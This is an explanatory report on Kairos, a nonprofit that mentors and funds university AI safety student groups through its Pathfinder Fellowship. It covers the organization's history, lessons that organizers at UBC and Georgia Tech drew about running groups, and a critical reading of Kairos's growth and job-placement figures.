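# Kairos and its support for university AI safety groups: programs, results and lessons

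## What is Kairos, and how does it support university AI safety groups?

Kairos is a nonprofit that helps people into careers in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Agustín Covarrubias and Neav Topaz founded it in mid-2024 as an offshoot of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). It began by supporting AI safety university groups, which are student-run clubs that teach about risks from advanced AI and help their members towards careers in reducing them. Kairos gives the students who found or run these clubs, known as organizers, a mentor and a budget. Since July 2025, it has done this through the Pathfinder Fellowship.

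Kairos provides most of the support that university AI safety groups get today, according to its job posting *Head of Groups* (2026). This is plausible because Open Philanthropy, the large grantmaker that used to fund the groups directly, closed its own program in 2025 and passed most of that work to Kairos.

### What a group does in a semester

UBC AI Safety, at the University of British Columbia in Vancouver, is a fair example of a new group, though a rather successful one. Two final-year undergraduates started it in 2024, and *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, by Lucy and Josh, describes its first year in detail. The founders began with a launch evening of talks, discussion and homemade sandwiches for more than 50 people. Their main program after that was an introductory fellowship, the usual first course at such groups, in which newcomers meet each week to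 discuss a reading. In the first term, 58 students applied. The founders accepted 32, sorted them into four discussion groups by timetable and technical knowledge, and led them through seven sessions on the *AI Safety Atlas*, an online textbook.

For students who wanted technical skills, the group ran a seven-week course on ARENA, a programming curriculum for aspiring safety researchers. The course had 15 places and met on Thursdays from 5 to 9 p.m., with a computer science PhD student there to answer questions. The group also ran a drop-in reading group on AI policy, which drew about five people a week and took its facilitators two to four hours to prepare for each time. Over the year, the group also held three socials, a speaker event and a one-day project sprint.

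Most of the budget went on food, at C$10 to C$13 per person per meal. At full attendance, seven dinners for the 32 people on the introductory course would cost C$2,200 to C$2,900. That is a small sum for a foundation, but most clubs at UBC have very little funding and don't serve free dinners.

Funders pay for the dinners because some of the students may later work on AI safety. The field is small, people in it want more colleagues, and many students have not yet settled on a career. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, a Kairos-funded project that looks for students to found new groups, cites a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks. Respondents named university groups more often than any other influence on their careers. But the survey covered people already working on these risks, so it doesn't show how many group members went on to something else, or how many respondents would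 have found the work anyway. Open Philanthropy (2024) wrote that its own data and more recent impact evaluations also suggested student groups were often very effective, but gave no figures.

### From a pilot at CEA to a separate organization

AI safety groups first got systematic help from CEA, which mainly supports the community around effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. CEA's Organizer Support Program (OSP) gave the organizers of EA groups three weeks of meetings with an experienced mentor before the semester began, along with workshops and templates. Many kept meeting their mentor throughout the semester. In 2023, CEA began inviting some AI safety organizers as a pilot.

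The plan that led to Kairos dates from the end of that year. In *Strategic Vision for AIS Group Support*, Covarrubias (2023) wrote that the biggest gap was the lack of specialized support for AI safety groups. The OSP pilot and a few retreats existed, but OSP's public identity was still heavily tied to EA, and there was little written material specifically for AI safety organizers. Covarrubias thought that copying the EA model would only partly work, because AI safety groups had to give their members technical training, which EA groups mostly did not, and explain themselves differently to outsiders while the field kept changing.

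Covarrubias proposed a website of guides for organizers, and estimated that one person working a third of full-time hours could build a basic version in about two months. He also proposed turning the OSP pilot into a separate program with its own mentors, the Fieldbuilder Support Program (FSP). ("Field-building" means bringing people, skills and institutions into a field, as distinct from doing its research.) The whole project would then leave CEA within about six months and take a separate name, partly so that it could reach students with no connection to EA. Covarrubias cited early signs that this kind of field-building was cost-effective, but he called even the most detailed models of it "still pretty simplistic" and suspected that they missed much of what groups do.

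CEA took Covarrubias on to incubate the project around February 2024. In April it advertised for a co-founder and said it meant to complete the spin-off within four months, though candidates would not learn until mid-July whether anyone would fund the project. CEA had seen early evidence that not all of the EA groups' methods carried over to AI safety groups. It also argued that an independent organization could recruit organizers more widely, since AI safety groups have no inherent link to EA. In a later review of its work, CEA described the spin-off as part of an effort to keep its own attention on EA groups.

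FSP was invitation-only until May 2024, when CEA's *Launch & Grow Your University Group* opened it to applicants and presented it as OSP's sister program. Topaz became the second co-founder, and both co-founders left CEA that summer. On October 25, 2024, Kairos announced itself publicly as the new home of FSP and the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR). SPAR is a remote, part-time program in which early-career people spend 5 to 20 hours a week for three months on a research project under an experienced AI safety researcher. It has since grown larger than FSP by headcount, but it trains researchers and has no direct role in running student groups.

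### How the funding came to Kairos

FSP gave organizers advice but no money, so the UBC founders had to deal with two organizations. Their FSP mentors helped them plan the year and apply for funding, which came from Open Philanthropy. Kairos's main backer, Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025.

Open Philanthropy had run its University Organizer Fellowship since 2022. It typically paid undergraduates in the United States the equivalent of $21 to $27 an hour for organizing, and older part-time organizers $25 to $32. It also covered group expenses, commonly $2,000 to $40,000 a year. It generally provided the money as grants to individuals.

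Open Philanthropy ended pay for undergraduates first. In late 2024 it said it would accept no new applications for undergraduate stipends after December 31, and that CEA would take over the funding of EA groups. In its surveys, organizers reported that stipends made a "substantive" though not enormous difference to their motivation and hours worked, and for some students determined whether they could organize at all. But organizers also reported that other students viewed the payments somewhat unfavorably, or that they themselves avoided mentioning them. Open Philanthropy called it a hard decision and concluded that students with unusual ideas to explain should not have to defend their pay as well. In a comment on the announcement, Oliver Habryka, the head of Lightcone Infrastructure, objected that choosing less cost-effective grants in order to look frugal wastes money, and that the real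 reason for doing so would be awkward to explain to the students a group hopes to attract. Another commenter wanted an exception for organizers with financial need, who can least afford to volunteer. Open Philanthropy did not make one, but in January 2025 it clarified that graduate students could still get stipends, because paying them is more usual and they give up more by spending time on organizing.

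In July 2025, Open Philanthropy closed the program and handed most AI safety group funding to Kairos. It had wanted for some time to move its small grants elsewhere because they take a lot of staff attention, but it had seen no clear candidate to take over the AI safety groups. It now judged that Kairos had a strong team and a substantive track record, and that organizers did better with more active support than a large grantmaker could give. Its announcement included no figures for that track record. Open Philanthropy stressed that it had not changed its mind about the value of student groups. Kairos argued that a smaller organization could better tailor its help to each group, and that organizers would find it easier to get mentorship and money from one program. The Pathfinder Fellowship replaced both FSP and Open Philanthropy's fellowship.

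### The Pathfinder Fellowship, step by step

When Kairos (2026) announced a new team to expand the work, it described Pathfinder's core offer up to then as "rather simple": money for groups and mentoring from other organizers. According to *Pathfinder Fellowship 2026 for Students* (Ogar, 2026), the fall 2026 round was open to undergraduates and graduates anywhere in the world who were helping to lead a university AI safety group or planning to found one, and who knew enough to explain the main concerns about AI to a beginner. The group need not be technical. Kairos' call for an earlier round, *Start an AI safety group with the Pathfinder Fellowship*, also welcomed groups on AI policy, security or the welfare of AI systems.

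Each organizer applies separately, even if several run the same group. According to Kairos' *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!* (2026), the whole application for the fall 2026 round was meant to take about an hour. Applicants answered background questions, wrote longer answers and recorded themselves answering two short questions. Kairos makes most decisions quickly and without an interview. In that round, applications closed on July 28, decisions were due on August 3 and the kickoff event was on August 7. This process depends on students coming forward, and the AI Safety Seeding Initiative exists because Kairos did not have the staff to look for founders at universities without a group.

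Kairos then pairs each fellow with a mentor, normally someone who has organized a university group for at least a year. Some people are both mentors and fellows at the same time. Returning mentors also have to apply again. According to Kairos' *Apply to be a mentor for Pathfinder* (2025), matches take into account the languages mentors speak, where they live, and which groups they prefer, such as very new groups, policy groups or groups in poorer countries. Applicants also record a short answer on what a group's main priorities should be. Kairos especially wanted senior mentors, who take on four or more fellows and, in its view, produce a major part of the program's value.

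The call schedule dates back to OSP. Under the fall 2025 terms in Kairos' *Apply as a Mentor*, a mentor and fellow talk for an hour a week for three weeks, then meet "monthly or bimonthly" for the rest of the semester. The mentor also has a half-hour check-in with Kairos about once a month, and receives $100 for the first three calls and $300 for continuing through the semester. A fellow who moves to monthly calls probably gets about six hours with a mentor in all, about half of them in the first three weeks, so the program relies heavily on those early calls.

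Those weeks go mostly into planning. In FSP, mentor and organizer worked through a Kairos planning document for the semester, and Pathfinder has added a budget to that exercise. In a testimonial on Kairos' *Pathfinder Fellowship* page, an organizer from Durham University described getting feedback on new activities from the first idea through outreach to evaluation. Kairos chose the testimonial, but it gives a sense of what the calls cover.

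When the program started, Kairos promised each group $500 at the outset and longer-term funding once the fellow had drafted a budget with the mentor's help. The $500 would buy dinner for UBC's introductory course only about twice, but early funding is useful. The UBC founders held their launch event before they knew whether they would have any money. The later budget can cover room bookings, speakers, computing time for technical projects and pizza. Some graduate students can also get a stipend for their time, but undergraduates cannot, in keeping with Open Philanthropy's earlier restriction.

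### Who holds the money

A student club is usually not a separate legal entity, so even an official university club may be unable to receive a grant in its own name. This is why Open Philanthropy paid individuals. A student might then have thousands of dollars for the club's pizza in a personal bank account and have to explain the money on a tax return.

Pathfinder gets around this with fiscal sponsorship, in which an established nonprofit gives a project legal status and handles its administration. GovAI, a research institute that helps new organizations find sponsors, lists this work as payroll, accounting and legal compliance. Pathfinder's sponsor is the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which the EA Forum describes as a US public charity, founded in 2017, that gives free services to university research groups working on existential risk. Kairos provides the money, and organizers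 get a payment card with a spending cap. They pay for rooms or food directly, so nothing passes through their own accounts and the spending is easier to track. Groups with their own registered legal entity receive an ordinary grant instead, according to Kairos' *Apply for a Pathfinder Support Grant*. When Pathfinder launched, Kairos had not settled how to pay graduate stipends and thought BERI might hire the students as contractors or employees.

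For groups that Open Philanthropy already funded, the main changes were the card and the mentor. Kairos said the bar for entry would be much the same, with slightly different criteria, and groups would get similar amounts. The old range of $2,000 to $40,000 a year is therefore a reasonable guide to what a group could expect at the start. FSP's organizers, by contrast, no longer had to go to a second organization for money.

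### Grants, guides and workshops

Pathfinder Support Grants provide funding without mentorship, mainly to people who have already been through Pathfinder or FSP. They can also supplement the budget for a single event, such as a hackathon. Organizers can apply at any time of year by submitting their goals and a budget for the coming semester. In 2025, Kairos promised on its *Pathfinder Support Grants* page to answer within a month. For spring 2026, however, it committed to processing applications received by November 23 no later than February 2, ten weeks after that date, which could be too late for a group that recruits at a club fair in January.

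The guides that Covarrubias proposed in 2023 became Kairos' *AI Safety Groups Resource Center*. It holds dozens of articles on strategy and the logistics of running a group, some of them adapted from the writing of Nikola Jurković, an organizer at Harvard. It also lists courses, fellowships and jobs to pass on to members, with green dots next to the ones Kairos particularly recommends.

Kairos also runs OASIS, in-person workshops for a smaller group of established organizers. Constellation, an AI safety research center in Berkeley, ran the first one as a small retreat where leading organizers planned their semester. Kairos has kept the workshops in the Bay Area and brought in speakers from organizations such as Redwood Research, which works on technical AI safety, and the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop.

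## What have group organizers learned about running a group?

Pathfinder's mentors can only pass on what organizers have worked out themselves, and in 2024 much of that was still guesswork. There were about 70 university AI safety groups, up from almost none a few years earlier, and most were very new.

Covarrubias and a co-author who posts as Ovic tried to pool what organizers knew in *AI Safety University Organizing: Early Takeaways from Thirteen Groups*, published on October 2, 2024. They began in June with an online meeting of 13 current and prospective organizers from nine universities. They then asked organizers at 11 universities for separate accounts of about two pages, and received seven. They had considered a joint guide, but worried that people drafting together would absorb each other's opinions. They turned the main points into 21 claims, and about 15 organizers voted on these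 in August at the OASIS 3.0 workshop. The organizers also marked the claims they wanted to discuss, then talked through eight, most of them controversial.

| Claim | For | Against | Wanted to discuss | Confidence label in the write-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do readings during the session | 9 | 2 | 0 | Very confident |
| Accept fewer than about half of applicants to introductory fellowships | 9 | 2 | 5 | Very confident |
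| Mention catastrophic risk in advertising | 9 | 0.5 | 3 | Very confident |
| Most groups do too little outreach to faculty | 8 | 3 | 7 | Very confident |
| Research projects are a good next step after the introductory course | 7 | 5 | 6 | Uncertain |
| Technical bootcamps demand too much to be worth running | 3.5 | 5 | 4 | Uncertain |
| Introductory fellowships should include hands-on work | 2.5 | 7 | 5 | Uncertain |
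| Select for talent over motivation | 3 | 9 | All | Uncertain |
| Sharing socials with the effective altruism club is fine | 3.5 | 9 | 7 | Uncertain (for the claim that groups should keep their distance) |

The half votes presumably came from people who were torn. The write-up's 27 recommendations also draw on the written accounts and the discussions. Their labels fit the votes well where organizers agreed with a claim, but can mislead where organizers rejected one. Hands-on introductory content is labeled "beneficial" but uncertain, although organizers voted 7 to 2.5 against it. Selecting for talent over motivation is also listed as advice, although organizers voted 9 to 3 against it. "Uncertain" seems to have meant that organizers disagreed, but someone who only skimmed the headings would get the minority view.

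A poll like this is decent evidence of what experienced organizers believe, and the 9-to-2 answers are a reasonable starting point for a newcomer. It is much weaker evidence that the advice works, because nobody compared groups that followed it with groups that didn't. The voters were also people who attend organizer workshops, and they had probably learned some of their opinions from each other. The close votes provide very little information, because if organizers in general were evenly split, 12 picked at random would still favor a claim by at least 7 to 5 about 40% of the time.

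Two groups, UBC AI Safety and the larger AI Safety Initiative at Georgia Tech in Atlanta, have since published enough detail to check some of the advice. *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, by Yixiong and Parv, describes the Georgia Tech group in 2024–25. *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*, by Khire, yix and colleagues, covers the following year, when more than 15 members found AI safety roles.

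### Readings and admissions

The write-up recommends reading in the session because many participants skim or skip the material at home, and discussion goes better when everyone has just read the same thing. It also recommends printing the readings so that nobody switches to another browser tab. The Harvard AI Safety Team already did something similar in its first semester, when members usually read silently for about an hour. But at the time of the poll, a large share of groups, perhaps most, still set readings as homework.

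Each meeting of UBC's introductory course had an hour of silent reading and an hour of discussion, with no work between meetings. Lucy and Josh thought their retention was strong compared with what they had heard from other groups, though they suspected that serving dinner also helped. Sixteen of the 32 people they had admitted answered a survey after the last session, so apparently at least half were still coming.

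In 2025–26, many participants in the Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative stopped doing the readings assigned as homework, and its technical discussion groups ended at about half their starting size. The organizers are now considering moving the readings back into longer sessions. Their experience supports the poll's advice, although the attendance figures alone don't show that UBC did any better.

The advice to be selective has weaker support. Organizers thought that rejecting more than half of applicants improved the discussion groups, provided that enough people applied. They also wanted applications to take at least 15 minutes, to deter people who would soon drop out. But UBC accepted 55% of its first-term applicants, and Georgia Tech probably accepted well over half in 2024–25, when it had more than 160 applications and ran 16 discussion groups of six to eight students.

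In fall 2025 Georgia Tech was stricter and took about 58 of 150 technical applicants. Its organizers later concluded that they had missed several great people for lack of room. In spring they took 68 of 88, and they now advise other groups to run more fellowships whenever there are promising applicants, because selection is "noisy". That seems right given what Yixiong and Parv estimated about the introductory course: fewer than 20% of participants became engaged members, but over 90% of the group's organizers and engaged members had taken it. If nearly all future organizers come through the course, and an application form can't reliably identify them, a group that rejects half its applicants to improve the discussion will likely turn away some of its future organizers.

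### Finding students and telling them what the group is about

The write-up and the groups both recommend advertising through mailing lists. Department newsletters were by far UBC's most effective outreach, and required only an email to the staff who ran them. Stalls at two club fairs added around 100 interested people, but took a long time and often missed the most promising students. Georgia Tech got the best return from lists sorted by degree level and major. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* (2022) also reports success with promotion through advanced computer science and math classes.

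It is harder to decide what the email should tell students. Organizers voted 9 to 0.5 for mentioning catastrophic risk, and UBC's group ran into trouble after being vague about it. Its founders cared most about catastrophic and existential risks, but defined AI safety broadly enough to include bias, misinformation and deepfakes. Most of the people who joined were mainly interested in those present-day problems, and the two sides kept pulling the group in different directions. The founders later focused their programs on extreme risks, though they weren't sure how well members took the change. They now advise new groups that care about catastrophic risk to start small, establish that focus, and expand afterwards.

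The same voters rejected, by 8 to 3.5, the claim that groups should be as truthful as possible in their outreach, "including being ~doomy". The claim combines honesty with a gloomy tone, so the vote can't show which one they objected to. According to the write-up, organizers wanted to be upfront about the focus on catastrophic risk and thought there were many ways to phrase it.

Some organizers were also wary of the link with effective altruism (EA). Some students interested in AI safety stay away from a group that looks like an EA club, and some EA members stay away for the opposite reason. Other organizers said that the two clubs often share leaders and can motivate each other. The suggested compromise was an occasional joint event. A new group also has a practical reason not to keep too much distance, because it may find teammates at its university's EA club. UBC's founders looked for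 their first teammates there, among other places.

Professors are harder to reach than students. UBC's founders tried networking events and cold emails with little success, and few professors nearby cared about AI safety. Georgia Tech's organizers reported no actively interested professors at first, but in 2025–26 they met individually with about eight new ones. Those meetings led to several projects, a free conference room, and verbal commitments from at least six faculty members to contribute to a planned research center. *Reflections on building an AI policy student group*, about George Washington University, also describes a lot of faculty interest that nobody has yet made very good use of. The 8-to-3 vote for more faculty outreach looks sound, at least for a group with enough people to sustain it.

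### Projects and technical courses

Before the poll, *AI safety groups should imitate career development clubs* had argued that machine learning students probably prefer projects and skill-building to discussion. It cited a project-heavy curriculum at the University of Southern California, which attracted 30 students with strong machine learning backgrounds in its first semester. At OASIS, supporters of hands-on work similarly argued that it attracts "doers". Their opponents had seen too many students leave take-home coding exercises unfinished. Organizers in Buenos Aires also found that most participants did the reading but almost none did the exercises.

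The UBC group tried twice to get people from its introductory course to do a short project. The first attempt was an optional sprint during the mid-term reading break. A few people expressed interest, but nobody did a project. The second was a small hackathon without mentors in the week before finals, and two people came. Both were so badly timed that they are weak evidence about projects in general. The founders think they should have made a project compulsory and told applicants so from the start. Their successors plan to add a project to each program.

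Georgia Tech's group had better luck when it organized a track on testing language models at the university's main AI hackathon, which already drew people who build things. About half of those who submitted something later took the introductory course or became engaged members. People who finish a hackathon project are unusually motivated to begin with, so the event may have helped the group find motivated people more than it changed them, which is still useful for a student group.

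Research projects take longer and need someone to supervise them. The 7-to-5 vote reflected a disagreement about whether student groups should teach research at all, when a university lab may do it better and programs such as SPAR exist for the purpose. But SPAR has become very competitive. An organizer at the University of Chicago, commenting on Yixiong and Parv's post, argued that this leaves a gap for first-year students with no research experience. Experienced organizers there manage projects, with some outside mentoring, and the commenter thought starting early could get a student a first AI safety job about a year sooner. Georgia Tech's organizers replied that fewer than 5% of the new undergraduates who wanted to do research with them had no previous exposure to it. They cared more about getting people to a first publication.

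The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative has found it difficult to move course graduates into research. It first gave them project ideas, put them in teams and had its organizers mentor them. It expected only two of the six projects to produce something publishable, and those two ran far over schedule. Participants and managers both blamed a lack of time. The organizers also noticed that agreeing to join a project took no effort, so the arrangement didn't select the most committed people. They then asked students to propose their own follow-ups to SPAR projects and offered help in finding a mentor, but nobody went on to pursue a project independently.

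The two groups had very different results with technical courses based on ARENA. At UBC, 26 people applied and few of the 15 admitted dropped out, although other groups had warned the founders to expect a sharp decline. Justice, the PhD student who ran the course, attributed this mostly to luck and food. Participants also worked mainly on their own, which may have made them more invested in the problems. But they got only halfway through the introductory chapter, while Justice believed that groups meeting for eight hours a week typically got halfway through the next one. Justice would now hold one eight-hour session on a weekend day, since students arrived tired on Thursday evenings. The organizers at OASIS had likewise voted 6 to 2 for a few long sessions over short weekly ones.

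Georgia Tech started its version in March 2025. Students worked through the material in groups, kept each other on track and asked for help when they needed it. Eight people had joined when Yixiong and Parv wrote about it, and most planned to become full-time safety researchers. A year later, about 40 had taken part but only two were still working with the group, and the organizers dropped the program. They concluded that a demanding curriculum doesn't work with so little contact, and replaced it with workshops of two to three hours. The two cases suggest that organizers were right not to dismiss these courses, but that a group should probably not run one unless a capable person attends in person every week.

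### Whether a course changes anyone's career

Josh, a founder of the UBC group, started it partly because he optimistically believed that students think so little about their choice of career that good arguments about AI risk would be enough to redirect many of them. To test this, the founders asked participants after the first and last sessions of the introductory course to anonymously rate, on a five-point scale, their intention to pursue a career reducing global catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

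The mean rose from 3.41 (22 responses) to 3.69 (16 responses), while the median stayed at 3.5. This small rise may not reflect any change of mind, because the less interested people may have stopped coming. If the 16 at the end were among the original 22, and the six who were missing had averaged about 2.7 at the start, the mean would have risen by this much without anyone changing their answer. The founders forgot to repeat the survey in the second semester.

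Josh concluded that a big effect was unlikely, and he hadn't noticed people changing their plans in the discussions either. I think that is a fair conclusion about the typical participant. But the founders' goal was for at least four people to be working on AI safety within two years because of the group, and a few people could easily have changed course without it showing in an average over 16. The founders know of about seven former participants who now work in the field, and guess that the group is part of the reason for at least some of them.

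Josh attributed the modest result partly to the shortage of paid jobs, the lack of local role models and the months or years it often takes to absorb the arguments. Georgia Tech's organizers also think that people need frequent contact before they will consider a different career, and they call one-to-one conversations "probably your most underused tool". Their leaders have about four a week with newcomers. They credit these conversations with three successes. One is Parv, who became an organizer after a dinner with Yixiong and is now chief of staff at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The three stories are hand-picked, and one of the people already had research of his own to talk about, but a weekly conversation takes very little effort to try.

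### Undergraduates or graduate students

Organizers had long found graduate students hard to attract, especially if the group had none already, and suggested offering them roles as mentors or leaders. *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups*, based largely on ideas from OASIS 4.0 in January 2025, argued that AI might soon make human safety researchers largely obsolete, so groups should prioritize graduate students and skilled researchers, who could do useful work within two or three years. A commenter disagreed, saying that people with little experience in AI safety had often produced some of the best work, and thought undergraduates would often look more promising over so short a period.

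At Georgia Tech, Yixiong and Parv mostly favored recruiting graduate students. They thought a good first-year undergraduate would need at least two years to become skilled enough for industry, while most graduate students only had to redirect their research. They still saw a case for recruiting first-years, who are often undecided about their careers and can help run the group for longer. But for 2025–26 they planned to advertise less to undergraduates and hold more events for graduate students.

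Undergraduates were still a large part of the group. They made up 18 of about 58 people admitted to the technical course in fall 2025, and 38 of 68 in spring. The group has not broken down its 15-plus placements by degree, so its successful year doesn't settle whether to prefer graduate students. Kairos (2026) has since become more optimistic about early-career people, because the most promising ones now seem to start contributing within months. If that is true, the main reason for preferring graduate students is weaker than it looked in 2025.

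### Handing over to the next students

Every group loses its leaders to graduation, and UBC's group had only one academic year before it lost its founders. The founders knew this from the start but still found it hard to choose successors. Only one person from the first-term introductory course wanted to lead a discussion group in the second term. The launch event was a better source of successors, since three people offered to help that evening and two of them were on the core team by the end of the year. The founders advise others to meet their most engaged members individually, well before the end of the year, and to have everyone on the team document their role.

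If a group lapses, someone has to do the hard work of founding it again. *Help us launch AI safety university groups* lists the two main downsides of founding a group as the time it takes and the fear of becoming "the AI safety person" on campus, usually alone. A successor avoids much of this if the outgoing leaders leave usable records. Yixiong and Parv recommend how-to guides for recurring tasks and a directory of contacts. *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* adds account passwords and notes on past failures, and treats it as a warning sign if an interested student has to ask someone how to apply for a leadership role.

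Documents can't pass on everything, so it also recommends giving likely successors more responsibility over time. Georgia Tech's group sends a call for organizers to promising course graduates each semester. More recently it has put new recruits through a two-week trial, which shows how quickly they reply and whether they finish what they take on. It then pairs new team members with experienced organizers for talks of 15 to 30 minutes every week or two. In April 2026 Georgia Tech identified Rocio Perales Valdes, one of the group's co-directors, as a second-year student, so Perales Valdes could have much longer to train a successor than UBC's founders did.

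## How many groups has Kairos reached, and what has come of it?

Kairos supported more than 100 organizers a semester in 2026, about three times as many as in fall 2024. It has identified around 80 people who took full-time jobs in AI safety after going through one of its programs. But it hasn't said how many of them ran a student group, and most people in its programs do research through SPAR. Kairos does not appear to have published a full evaluation of either FSP or Pathfinder, so information about how its work with groups is going is scattered across announcements, web pages and job postings.

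### Organizers in each round

CEA published the first count, which covers the fall 2024 round, the first that FSP ran independently. The later figures come from a spring 2025 job posting by Kairos, its profile on the job site Idealist, and its September 2026 funding announcement.

| Semester | Program | Organizers | Groups or universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall 2024 | FSP | 35 | 31 groups |
| Spring 2025 | FSP | No count found | "Network" of about 50 groups |
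| Fall 2025 | Pathfinder | 65 | 51 universities in 11 countries |
| Spring 2026 | Pathfinder | No count found | No count found |
| 2026, semester not specified | Pathfinder | Over 100 | No count found |

Neither spring round has a count of organizers. FSP recruited mentors for spring 2025 until November 15, 2024, according to Kairos' *Apply for FSP Spring '25!*, and Kairos took applications for the spring 2026 round of Pathfinder until November 23, 2025. Kairos' homepage allows a rough estimate for spring 2025. By early 2026, it listed more than 120 organizers supported in total. The fall 2024 and fall 2025 rounds had 100 places between them, so at least 20 organizers must have come from elsewhere, most likely the spring 2025 round or the earlier pilot. The number would be higher if some people took part in both fall rounds.

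Kairos says FSP grew from 15 organizers per semester to over 100, nearly sevenfold. Starting from CEA's 35, the growth is about threefold. Kairos doesn't say which semester it is counting from, but the 15 may refer to an earlier round, when FSP was still part of CEA and invitation-only. There had apparently been a round before the one with 35 people, since Kairos described FSP in October 2024 as being in its second iteration. The 35 is the better baseline for what Kairos has done as a separate organization.

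Threefold growth in two years is still fast. CEA's program for EA groups accepted 97 organizers from 66 groups in fall 2024, when FSP was about a third of its size. Pathfinder has since reached roughly that headcount, but it may be less geographically spread out. Its 51 universities in fall 2025 were in 11 countries, while CEA's 66 groups were in 25.

Some of the growth also came from the change in funding. Once Open Philanthropy had handed over its grants, the organizers it used to fund had a reason to apply to Pathfinder. The rise from 35 to 65 therefore probably includes people who were already running funded groups.

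### Groups supported and groups in existence

Organizers apply individually, so there are more fellows than groups. The 65 fellows Kairos reported for fall 2025 came from 51 universities, about 1.3 fellows per university. At the same ratio, 100 organizers would come from just under 80 universities.

The number of groups that exist is less clear. In October 2025, Kairos credited Pathfinder with growing the worldwide network of AI safety university groups "from a few dozen to nearly 100". But its co-founder, Covarrubias, had put the number at about 70 in October 2024, the month Kairos announced itself. If 70 was right, the network grew by fewer than 30 groups in Kairos' first year. "A few dozen" fits December 2023 better, before Kairos existed, when Covarrubias wrote that there were "dozens of active AI Safety groups".

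The "network of ~50" in the spring 2025 job posting is also lower than 70. Presumably these 50 were the groups in touch with FSP, since the number of groups is unlikely to have fallen by 20 over one winter. The program may not have mentored all of them. The undated web page for Kairos' *Fieldbuilder Support Program* mentions organizers at over 35 universities.

In September 2026, Kairos advertised for a head of its groups team and again put the number of groups at "nearly 100", although Pathfinder had grown from 65 organizers to over 100 in the meantime. New groups may have only replaced those that closed, or more students from each group may have applied. Most likely, Kairos reused a sentence from its old job posting, in which case nobody outside Kairos knows whether the network grew in 2026.

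Kairos also says on its homepage that it has "incubated" more than 40 groups, but doesn't define the word. If it had founded 40 groups on top of the 70 that existed in late 2024, there would be about 110, which is more than it reports. Some groups may have closed, or the 40 may include young groups that already existed when Kairos began to help them. Tzu Kit Chan, an advisor to the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, has also seeded or mentored more than 50 groups around the world, according to the initiative. Some of these could easily be among Kairos' 40, so adding such figures together could count some groups twice.

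Some groups seem to disappear. Chin and Rodskog (2026), in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, list the University of Southern California among the strong universities without a group, although it had an AI safety curriculum a few years earlier. Either the organizers left without successors or the list missed the group. According to the same post, only 37 of the top 100 universities in the United States have a group, and about 200,000 students attend top-30 universities without one.

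### The first $1.4 million

By October 2025, Kairos had given groups more than $1.4 million in grants. FSP gave organizers no money, so Kairos must have awarded nearly all of this in the about three months after it took over the funding.

The $1.4 million averages about $14,000 for each of nearly 100 groups, or about $27,000 for each of the 51 universities with fellows that fall. Both figures are within the range that Open Philanthropy used to pay for a year of group expenses. But the averages could be misleading, because the total may include stipends for graduate students and grants to experienced organizers outside the fellowship. Kairos gave no breakdown, so it's unclear whether a few large groups received most of the money. A breakdown will matter more now that Kairos has $9.5 million for groups over the next two years.

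### Around 80 people in AI safety jobs

In October 2025, Kairos said it had helped "dozens" of people land AI safety roles but did not explain how it knew. A year later, it went through all its past program data and used an AI agent to search for people who now work full-time in AI safety. Staff then checked each person by hand to confirm that the agent was right and that Kairos would consider the employer a mission-aligned organization in AI safety or policy. They confirmed around 80 people. Kairos calls this a "shallow retrospective" and considers the estimate conservative.

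The figure is probably conservative as a headcount. Checking by hand can remove people the agent wrongly included, but it can't recover those the agent missed, such as someone with a common name or no public profile. The search also looked for people who work in the field now, so it would miss anyone who has since left. And Kairos says it set a relatively high bar for which employers counted.

The search has a bigger omission for student groups. Kairos keeps records of the people in its own programs, so it knows about an organizer but usually not about the 30 students who took the organizer's introductory course, and those students are the main reason for funding a group. Georgia Tech's 15-plus placements in a single year suggest how many the search could have missed, though the group may have counted roles less strictly. The omission matters less if *The short timelines strategy for AI safety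 university groups* is right that the most impactful careers to come out of these groups have often been the organizers' own.

But only about one in eight of the people Kairos has records for is an organizer. In early 2026, its homepage listed over 120 organizers and over 800 SPAR participants. Many SPAR participants are probably closer to a research job than undergraduates who run clubs are. Kairos has not said how many of the 80 came from each program. They could include three organizers or thirty, and the case for Pathfinder depends heavily on that number.

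The 80 don't give a placement rate either. Kairos says it has trained more than 1,200 people, and 80 out of 1,200 is a little under 7%. But it had trained only about 600 by October 2025, so roughly half of the 1,200 joined within the past year. Many of them have had little time to look for a job, and many organizers haven't graduated yet. If all 80 came from the first 600, the rate would be 13%. Even that could be wrong, because the search covered "all historical program data". SPAR was already on its fifth round when Kairos launched, so the data may include people from earlier rounds who are not among the 1,200.

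### Would they have found the jobs anyway?

Kairos acknowledges that it can't be sure how many of the 80 would be working in AI safety without its programs, but it thinks the programs are the main reason for a large fraction of these careers. It argues that the programs reach people early, and that many of the 80 had been in no other AI safety program. It also surveys participants before and after the programs.

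The point about other programs is the most informative of these because it rules out another program as the explanation. But a person can read about AI safety for years before applying to a program, and Kairos' records may not show it. Such a person might also have joined another program if Kairos had turned them down.

Kairos reaching people early is weaker evidence. Early contact makes it more likely that Kairos introduced them to the field, but it also leaves more time for something else to have done so. The surveys could help, but Kairos doesn't seem to have published them, and dropouts could make the results hard to interpret, as with the UBC group's survey.

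These outcomes have no comparison group. SPAR received 6,000 applications for its latest round and expected to accept well over 500 people, so it would reject about nine in ten applicants. Those who get in have already convinced someone that they are promising, and some would have done well without the program. Pathfinder's applicants probably already cared about AI risk, since few students would run a club about it otherwise.

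Kairos could learn a lot by running the same search on people it narrowly rejected, and it already has the applications and the search method. If those people had found AI safety jobs almost as often as participants had, the programs would deserve little of the credit for the 80. A much lower rate would be far better evidence of the programs' effect than Kairos has now. The comparison would be imperfect because the people it narrowly accepted would still be slightly stronger.

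### What organizers think of the support

The testimonials that Kairos published on the Pathfinder website are more directly about groups. In the strongest, João, an organizer at Fundação Getulio Vargas in Brazil, believes the group there "wouldn't even exist" without the program and estimates that, if it did, it would have been "around 5 times less impactful".

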